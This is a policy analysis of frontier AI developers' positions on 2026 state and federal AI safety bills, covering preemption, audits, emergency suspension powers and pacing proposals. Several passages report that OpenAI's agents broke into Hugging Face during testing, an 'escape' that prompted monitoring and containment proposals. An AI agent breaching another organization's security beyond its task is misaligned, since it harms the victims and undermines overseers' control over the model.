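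One of the draft's legal arguments, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, closely resembled an idea the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The firm had invested in OpenAI, but an investor's proposal is not evidence of what OpenAI wanted. The order the president signed in December kept the task force.

### From opposing state laws to matching them

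By July 2026, OpenAI was encouraging states to pass AI laws, provided that the laws were similar to one another. Lehane said they should all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. SB 1047 had contained versions of all three requirements, but in 2024 OpenAI had told Wiener to leave the matter to the federal government.

The change is easier to understand if the original objection was largely to how strict SB 1047 was. SB 53 also deals with biological and nuclear weapons and relies on California's attorney general, so the national security argument applies to it too. But it doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model, and its fines are capped at $1 million. Once California's law was in force, OpenAI also had less reason to oppose a second and third matching law, because it had already done much of the work to comply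 with them.

Lehane's policy was meant to limit the states as well as encourage them. He warned against "policy creep" beyond the shared elements and wrote that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. If every state followed this advice, none would go much further than the others, even if Congress never passed a law.

About five weeks later, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI itself urged California to add requirements for monitoring models during training and testing, and for stronger cybersecurity. Unless New York and Illinois made the same changes, this would have created the kind of difference between states that Lehane had warned about.

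Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had a clear interest in requiring competitors to adopt them too. This is consistent with the universality argument, which assumes that companies want their rivals bound by the precautions they take themselves. Kimura's worry about smaller developers depends on whom the new duties would cover, since most start-ups would be exempt if the duties applied only above SB 53's revenue threshold.

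On September 3, the legislators behind the three state laws issued their own call for developers to negotiate a pacing agreement, because they judged that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) did not mention OpenAI's policy of matching laws. It described the sponsors' statutes as the strongest enacted "so far", which suggests that they did not regard the shared elements as an upper limit. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, linked the request to the Hugging Face break-in and to the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk.

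An agreement among developers could include companies in China or France that no American state can effectively regulate, so it partly addresses OpenAI's complaint about Chinese rivals. But it would bind only the companies that chose to join.

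## What binding national rules did developers propose in 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal rules on frontier AI in June 2026. Unlike the voluntary pact that state legislators asked for in September, these rules would also bind developers that did not agree to them. In August, ARI (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, named the same three companies as leading developers with a blueprint for federal law. Microsoft, Meta and xAI have no known equivalent from 2026, and Microsoft's licensing plan dates from 2023. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September call for slower development. Musk's response fell well short of a proposal for binding rules.

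### Who could stop a release?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dated June 2, starts from what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common. OpenAI wants Congress to enact those duties nationally, including published safety frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports, and then to override state laws on the same risks. It would also make the most capable models go through an evaluation by CAISI before their public release:

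1. CAISI tests what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains.
2. It recommends changes, but has no power to approve or block the release.
3. The developer decides whether to go ahead, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
4. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty.

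Fatima Faisal Khan reviewed this plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology. For catastrophic risks, she thinks its weakest point is that nobody can stop a release, because disclosure and later liability can't undo a catastrophe. The missed-deadline rule adds to the problem because it weakens the requirement most when the agency is busiest. If CAISI needs 20 days for each evaluation, handles one at a time and has a 45-day deadline, then when three labs submit models on the same day, the third can release its model on day 45, although CAISI wouldn't finish testing it until day 60. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

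Khan also worries that Congress could override state laws before the CAISI evaluations begin. Congress can do that in a day, but OpenAI would start the evaluations only once the agency had enough expertise, which could take years. OpenAI says that preemption should come with a complete federal framework in place. But Khan points out that nobody has agreed on how to measure some of the risks the framework covers, such as loss of control, and that OpenAI never defines the "severe risk" on which several duties depend.

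Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's plan. It covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. In the accompanying essay, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. In the framework itself, Anthropic recommends most of the proposed duties outright but presents the power to block more tentatively, as a set of "possible approaches".

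Under the main approach, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It could do so if a developer hadn't completed its reports or evaluations, if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. Anthropic suggests several checks on this power, including a rule that no developer may be "advantaged or disadvantaged" for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities and evaluation record. None of the other proposals comes as close to writing equal treatment into law.

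The two plans therefore have opposite weaknesses. OpenAI's evaluator sees a model before its public release but can't stop it. Anthropic's framework might let an agency stop a model, but it doesn't require an evaluator's review before each release. Evaluators instead review the developer's risk reports at regular intervals.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. It would be modeled partly on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The FARO's board would include both industry representatives and independent directors. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a lab would attest that it had followed its own safety framework. Auditors would check this once a year and report confidentially to the FARO.

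Google describes organizations of this type as writing and enforcing binding rules, but doesn't say whether the FARO could stop a release. Walker (2026), introducing the paper, called the audits "independent, voluntary", so even these probably wouldn't be compulsory at first. The idea has still had some influence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body on July 14, and Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

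### What Anthropic asked for in private

On October 16, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it represented the company's public June framework, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank.

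Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, initially for 45 days.

| | Public framework (June) | Private draft (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, or missing or inadequate evaluations | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
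| Evaluators | Explore licensing; ratings and random assignment to stop labs from shopping around | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| State laws | Override only if federal law matches the framework's strongest measures, and then narrowly | Override state rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and evaluations |
| Later changes | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may update guidance | The Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

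Two parts of the draft had precedents. The framework already included going through a court as an option, and Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53. That law uses the figures to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose, and it gives nobody the power to block a model. The draft made them a condition for government action. It also made imminence a condition, whereas in June imminence had been a reason for the government to act before a court ruled.

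*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would license its evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators without a license would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, a court deciding whether to suspend a model would have to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and weigh the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. He thought the draft would probably make suspensions harder to get than they are now, because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic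 risk. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Congress had asked to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. Cimino promised to narrow the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold. He defended a demanding standard for blocking models, arguing that courts already handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers in a similar way. Mowshowitz answered that those dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI may be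 irreversible, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards.

The government's actions at the time may help explain the draft. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A company in that position might want a court to decide because it expects officials to treat it worse than its rivals, which is a complaint about equality. Hashim quotes a harsher explanation from Mowshowitz, that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. The sincere company in the two-company model would want its rivals' duties to be enforceable, so the draft counts somewhat against Anthropic. It counts less than a request for an exemption would, because the same high bar would protect every developer.

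### Which rivals would escape?

None of the proposals exempts foreign developers, and they differ more in how they treat small ones.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers of "the most capable" models; no figures | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's framework | Models above 10^25 operations, if the developer also has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Not mentioned |
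| Anthropic's draft bill | Models above 10^25 operations, in two tiers, with a revenue test of $500 million | Covered if they operate in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Google's paper | Models above 10^26 operations at first, then a test of capability | Covered when they launch a model on the US market |

Anthropic's framework doesn't mention nationality, but Anthropic probably didn't intend to exempt foreign labs. The company's earlier transparency framework would have applied to companies above its thresholds wherever they were based, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

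The financial tests matter more. The Asian lab that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $300 million over three years and spent $600 million used 20 times the computing power in Anthropic's threshold. It would still have no duties under the framework, because it is below both financial limits. The same would be true if it earned and spent those amounts every year, although the FRONTIER Act would then require a yearly audit. Google's paper has no revenue test, so the lab would have to join the FARO. Each proposal would treat an American start-up with the same figures the same way.

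DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations each, are below all the numerical thresholds. All three companies recognize this problem. Google wants a capability test to replace the computing threshold promptly, and Anthropic thinks one may make sense over time. In September, Lehane (2026) asked for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A capability test would fit the universality argument well because it would cover a rival that matched American models with a tenth of the computing power. But somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it. Officials could at least download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help.

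However, Lehane also wanted the rules to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and warned against turning safety policy into a policy on open weights. He wrote that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. That is a reasonable case for exempting them, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's warning to California a year earlier that Chinese companies would gain from escaping the rules. Many of those companies publish their weights and win customers on price. OpenAI was now willing to exempt such rivals from a national safety law as long as their models stayed behind the frontier, although Lehane expected open models to come closer to it.

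OpenAI's blueprint deals with foreign competition mainly in other ways. It would stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, and tighten controls on exports of advanced chips. Under the first measure, an unevaluated Chinese lab would lose any federal customers it had, but no others. The second might slow the lab down without making it more careful. Another gap, according to Khan, is that the duty to report incidents would do little about open-weight models from any country, because developers can't observe what happens to a model once others have downloaded it.

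### What would the rules cost their authors?

The June proposals would have required fairly little of the companies that wrote them. SB 53 already made OpenAI publish a safety framework, the Illinois law required audits, and OpenAI was already giving CAISI access to models before release. The proposals would have made CAISI's evaluations mandatory and required OpenAI to publish the findings. They would also have required regular outside assessments of its progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build ever more capable AI. In return, preemption would have spared OpenAI any stricter state law on the same risks.

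Anthropic was in a similar position. Its scaling policy already provided for risk reports, and the company was already publishing a detailed document on each major model when it endorsed SB 53. But its evaluators could now publish their disagreements with the company, and fines would rise with its worldwide revenue. The largest new burden would be the possible power to block its models, which the private draft weakened. Google would have risked least, since its labs would mostly attest to following their own framework and the audit reports would stay confidential.

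In the two-company model, even the reluctant company supported a rule once it had done most of the work of complying. We therefore can't tell from a developer's proposal to make its own practices law whether the developer is sincere or reluctant. The developer may also be raising the costs of competitors with different practices, although it has an innocent reason to start from its own, because it knows they are feasible.

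OpenAI went a little further in September, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its June blueprint asked for reports of incidents involving "deployed models", which might not have covered the break-in because it happened during a test. Lehane now wanted developers to notify the victims promptly when a model circumvented another organization's security during development or evaluation. He also said the law should require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior, which OpenAI had already begun to do more thoroughly with GPT-6 Astra.

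### A wait between models

Amodei's November plan would be much more burdensome. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei would let the government block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. For the speed limit, he suggests that a developer with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

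Suppose the new model would double the speed of a lab's research. In a 60-day wait, the lab's older models would do work that the new one could have done in 30 days. The wait would set the lab back by about 30 days, and a 90-day wait by about 45. A rival that the rule didn't cover, with an equally good model, would gain that much time with each generation. The argument for binding every provider is much more persuasive here than for a published framework, because the time lost to rivals is large and could build up.

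The effect among covered companies depends on how the law defines a "much stronger" model. If the law compares a model with the same developer's previous one, leaders and followers both wait, and the leader keeps its position. If it compares the model with the best in the market, only the leader waits, and the others catch up by a month or more. Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei first called for slower development. The first version would suit a company in that position, but supporting the second would mean giving up part of its lead.

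These are still principles rather than a bill. According to Mowshowitz, Cimino had said in October that Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. The wait would also be harder to impose on foreign labs than a testing requirement, because it concerns how a company uses a model internally. Evaluators inside an American lab could check that it was waiting, but a lab in Hangzhou that sells to Americans over the internet would have little reason to let them in, and an American regulator could probably only restrict its sales.

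## How did developers respond to the bills written in Congress?

A company's response to someone else's bill is better evidence of what it would accept than a plan it wrote itself. Between June and September 2026, members of Congress produced a discussion draft, a House bill and the outline of a Senate bill. Each combined national duties for frontier developers with limits on state laws. The clearest known response from a developer came on September 15, when OpenAI supported parts of the House bill.

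### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4 with four colleagues, two from each party. The text was 269 pages long, according to a Roll Call report reprinted by ArcaMax, and covered research and the workforce as well as frontier models.

The draft's safety duties came largely from state law. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, explains that large developers would have to publish plans for catastrophic risks and follow them, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to third-party audits. Developers that didn't comply could face fines and court injunctions. The draft would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and give CAISI a basis in law.

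In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, including on issues well beyond catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported, citing Trahan's office, that the draft would override a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data.

Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating", while the Washington Examiner reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Both could be right, since a trade group and a frontier developer may want different things from the same bill. But a critic's remark about Big Tech isn't evidence of any one company's view.

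Trahan answered the critics on June 9. She remained open to changes in the text but said that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### The July bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, after seven weeks of comments on the draft. The bill kept the draft's parts on frontier models but changed many of them.

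The bill's yearly audit would check only whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework, while the licensed verifier for a very large developer would judge whether the framework was good enough. The U.S. House text defines a framework as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

If the verifier recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that was adequate. The Commerce Department would see the findings and the verifier's opinion. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the advice, though the department's regulations could perhaps make some corrections mandatory. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

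The Secretary could then use the bill's emergency powers, which work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary judgment that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem.
2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
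3. The Secretary may replace the provisional order with a final one, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. But the bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and lets a developer sue over any other attempt. That would have given developers a way to fight the unexplained holds on releases that ARI had complained about, though officials could still have cited some other reason for stopping a model.

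The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee, and it was still in committee in early September. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee to consider amendments and vote on the bill that month. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills that cleared committee had reached the House floor by September 17.

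### Preemption that was narrower but permanent

The July bill's new bar on state laws had no end date, but it covered only three subjects, all concerning catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's training-data law would probably have survived, because the bill covered disclosures about training only where they related to catastrophic risk.

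| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws on developing AI models | Disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Licensed verifier | For large developers | For very large developers only; others classed as large need a yearly audit |
| Ways to enforce | Fines and injunctions | Fines, injunctions and emergency orders |
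| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

The July bill could be worth more or less to a developer than the June draft, depending on which state laws the developer objected to. Suppose that state laws on catastrophic risk cost a company 5 a year and other state laws on model development cost it 3. The June draft would save the company 8 a year for three years, for a total of 24. The July bill would save it only 5 a year, but the total would reach 25 by the fifth year. A company that expected to be in business for a decade and doubted that Congress would renew a three-year bar could prefer the July bill, even though it was narrower.

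The changes added some duties and removed others. Every frontier developer would have become subject to emergency orders, a large addition, but a company with $600 million in yearly revenue would no longer have needed a licensed verifier. The whistleblower protections also disappeared, although OpenAI was asking for them that same month.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, praised the July bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill sets no delay for its bar on state laws, but it would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. The sponsors listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace, so the duty to publish a framework could have lapsed for up to a year. The wait for licensed verifiers could have been longer,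 because that deadline runs from the day the Commerce Department licenses the first verifier with room for a client.

### The Senate talks

Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a separate bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

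The senators' bill would have gone further than requiring companies to publish and follow a framework. It would have created a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The government could also have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could have challenged the decision in federal court. Stan notes that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but the senators published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones.

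The negotiations quickly went wrong. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go. One difficulty was who would run the safety tests, since Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz told the reporters that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. No bill from the three senators was among the serious proposals in Congress in early December.

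### OpenAI's partial endorsement

On September 9, while the Senate talks still looked promising, Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" and that Congress should act before it adjourned. He added that this meant backing serious proposals even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. The company was also privately lobbying Congress for a national framework, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

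Six days later, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported the third-party audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of that kind. OpenAI had already asked Congress for yearly audits in its June blueprint, so the change was that it now supported audits in a bill it hadn't written.

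This reaches step three on the five-step scale, endorsement of a named text, but only for part of the text, since CBS News reported that OpenAI supported "parts of" the bill. Audits were easier for OpenAI to accept because Illinois already required them of large developers. The emergency powers would have been a harder test, because OpenAI's blueprint gave nobody the power to block a release, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development altogether. We can infer little from OpenAI's support for audits about whether it would accept that power.

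### The other developers

The technology trade association TechNet welcomed the July bill without endorsing it. Its president, Linda Moore, called the June draft "a constructive starting point" and looked forward to working with the sponsors on a "durable framework". An association can say this about almost any bill it hopes to amend, and it doesn't commit any of TechNet's members to anything.

Anthropic's view of the FRONTIER Act as a whole is unclear. Its own draft bill would have required the Commerce Department to ask a court to suspend a model, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary order the suspension first and has a court review the order later. This suggests the House bill was not Anthropic's first choice, but a company can circulate an alternative and still accept the original.

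The positions of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI on the bill are also unclear. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes about a dozen supporters from research institutes and advocacy groups, but no frontier developer. A sponsor collecting praise would leave out critics, and could also miss a company that responded later or wrote to the committee directly. The five companies' absence therefore doesn't show that they were silent, let alone that they opposed the bill.

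### Whose support moved?

Developers' reactions to the two House texts are a rough test of how much preemption mattered to them. A company that liked the June draft mainly because it removed state laws should have liked the July bill less, unless the company cared only about laws on catastrophic risk, while a company that wanted stronger national duties should have liked the July bill more.

Safety groups viewed the July bill more favorably than the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better". Nat Purser of AVERI, who had been concerned about the June version, credited the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some flaws fixed and thought it would be hard to pass. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, later backed the bill, according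 to Capitol Releases.

The sponsors answered the remaining complaints by asking for patience. In a press release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters said he had supported the June draft so that a better bill could follow, and that the process had worked. In the same release, Subramanyam conceded that the bill was "not perfect" but argued that Congress needed one that could pass.

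No developer is known to have become more or less supportive from one text to the other. TechNet responded politely to both. OpenAI has no documented response to the June draft, so its support in September doesn't show that it changed its mind about preemption.

Even a clear change in developers' responses would be hard to interpret, because other events occurred while the text of the bills was changing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in during the week the July bill appeared, and Representative Erin Houchin cited the escape when she introduced the bill with her colleagues. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Lehane wrote that OpenAI was supporting some California bills it had not endorsed before because of the recent jump in capabilities. The same jump might explain its support for federal audits, regardless of how the bill treated state laws.

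### Did support depend on preemption?

In March 2025, OpenAI treated preemption of state laws as its reward for voluntary cooperation. By September 2026, the company wanted mandatory duties. The June blueprint had asked Congress to override state laws, but Lehane's post did not.

The September record is still ambiguous. In his post, Lehane listed the audits in a pending Massachusetts bill among the measures OpenAI supported. Within a week he was supporting the audits in the FRONTIER Act, which would permanently stop states, including Massachusetts, from requiring audits. The two positions were consistent, since he had said that states should act until Congress did, but OpenAI was supporting state audits partly as a stopgap.

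Developers also had reason to like the July bill because it would have replaced the administration's unexplained holds on new models with a procedure that had deadlines and a way to go to court. In the two-company model, a federal duty costs 10 and removes state rules that cost 8. If the holds cost a company another 3, then even a company that saw no benefit in the safety duty would gain 1 (0 − 10 + 8 + 3). The emergency powers would reduce that gain, but a company might well prefer rare formal orders to frequent informal ones. Endorsing the July bill is therefore weak evidence that a company wanted the bill's safety duties.

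### Bills that leave stronger state laws alone

Trahan changed the preemption clause again in the fall. On November 19 she published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte's name was not on the new version, though she said they were still talking. He had presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulation, so the loss of that feature may be one reason for his absence, but neither has confirmed this.

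*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this version and two other proposals that were before Congress on December 4. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.
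- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These bills are a much better test of the companies' sincerity than the summer's bills because they don't include preemption. In the two-company model, the sincere company still supports a national duty without preemption, while the reluctant one opposes it. Two of the bills also contain ideas that developers proposed. Schiff's approval requirement is close to the license that Sam Altman requested in 2023 and rejected in 2025. The evaluators and limits on pace in the SAFE AI Act resemble what Dario Amodei asked for in November.

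Schiff's bill and the SAFE AI Act draft were only days old in early December, so a company's silence on them was weak evidence of its position. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

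## Whom must a rule cover for the playing field to be level?

Even a strict American law would bind a foreign lab mainly through its dealings with Americans. A developer could accept such a law because it covers everyone who sells in the United States, or oppose it because labs abroad could carry on as before. The developer could appeal to a level playing field in either case, because the phrase doesn't specify which competitors a rule must cover.

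### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "level playing field" comes from sport, where a sloping pitch favors the team running downhill. An early example of the idea in European law is the Treaty of Rome (1957), which founded the European Economic Community and required its six members to ensure equal pay for women and men. In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), the European Court of Justice explained that one aim was to protect companies in countries that already had equal pay from competitors in member countries that did not. The six governments adopted the rule even though mills in Switzerland or Japan remained free to pay women less.

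Later uses of the phrase also cover a limited set of players. The level playing field title in the EU's 2020 trade agreement with Britain restrains both sides from lowering labor or environmental standards to gain an advantage over the other. The EU's carbon levy on imports such as steel and cement evens out costs among companies selling in the EU, but a European steelmaker that exports may still compete abroad with companies that pay nothing for their emissions. The AI Act's recital on a level playing field likewise concerns providers in the EU market.

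Companies and politicians arguing about AI often don't name the competitors they have in mind, so listeners have to infer that set, or reference scope. The table gives a dated example of each common scope. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported President Trump's remark, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conditions for a pause.

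| Date | Speaker | Words | Competitors in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic, on SB 53 | "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional" | Large developers selling in California |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, to California | "set clear national standards" | Developers across the United States |
| December 2025 | European Commission spokesperson | EU tech rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies" | Companies selling in the EU |
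| September 2026 | President Trump | "We're leading China in AI" | American and Chinese labs |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, on a pause | labs "in multiple countries, agreeing to stop under the same conditions" | Every lab near the frontier |

### Two companies that widened the scope

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, warning of an exodus from California, although the bill also covered sellers based in other states. A year later, when SB 53 would also have covered those out-of-state sellers, OpenAI warned about Chinese companies instead. By June 2026, it was also asking for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown.

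An innocent explanation for the change is that Chinese competition was a more serious worry in 2025 than in 2024, because DeepSeek released its R1 model between the two letters. However, SB 53 also applied on paper to Chinese developers with Californian customers, and OpenAI's proposed voluntary substitute would have done no more than SB 53 to make them comply.

Anthropic widened the scope of the rules it supports even further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the company helped pass the California, New York and Illinois laws. He then calls for binding national tests and a coalition of democracies to coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he writes. He expects coordinated rules to be more effective and less burdensome to industry, so part of their appeal is uniformity rather than coverage.

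Anthropic kept supporting the state laws while it asked for wider ones, whereas in 2025 OpenAI cited the need for wider scope as a reason to replace a state bill. This difference matters more than the request for wider rules itself. Asking for a broader rule delays nothing if the company accepts the narrow one in the meantime, but a company that will accept no rule until a broader one exists can keep refusing for a very long time, because some competitor will remain outside the rules until they cover the whole world.

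### When is it reasonable to ask for more?

A rule on sales can give every seller in a market the same duties. Whether that is enough depends on where the harm falls and on what the rule costs a company outside that market.

In August 2026, OpenAI supported a California bill requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards for children. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year from such a chatbot in California and spends $4 million on the safeguards. Every competitor for those customers must provide safeguards too. A lab that sells only in China saves the $4 million but earns none of the $200 million. If the company paid for the safeguards out of a $2 billion research budget, its research spending would fall by 0.2 percent, which would hardly let the Chinese lab overtake it. The rule would also protect children in California whether or not China adopted it. It would therefore be unreasonable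 to demand that China adopt the rule first.

A pandemic is different because a virus made with the help of a foreign model could reach Americans even if nobody in the United States could buy that model. Suppose five labs, three of them American, have models that could help a novice cause an outbreak. Each lab adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk without safeguards and 0.2 with them. The total risk is 10 percent if no lab has safeguards, 4.6 percent (3 × 0.2 + 2 × 2) if a rule requires them only at the American labs, and 1 percent if it requires them at all five.

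Americans would have an excellent reason to want the wider rule, but they should still prefer the narrower one to nothing, since it removes more than half of the danger. The narrower rule would increase the total danger only if it drove so much business or talent to the two foreign labs that each one's contribution rose from 2 points to more than 4.7. These numbers are invented, but any company that opposes a local rule on biological risk needs some evidence that the rule would make uncovered labs considerably more dangerous, not just the observation that pandemics cross borders.

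### The China argument

Foreign labs matter most for rules that limit the speed of development. The 60-day wait that Amodei suggested could delay a lab by about 30 days with each new generation of models. Suppose American labs are six months ahead of Chinese ones and produce three generations a year. If the Chinese labs kept their pace, the wait would cut the American lead by three months a year and eliminate it after two years. No rule on sales in the United States would prevent this, because a lab in Hangzhou can develop models without selling any to Americans.

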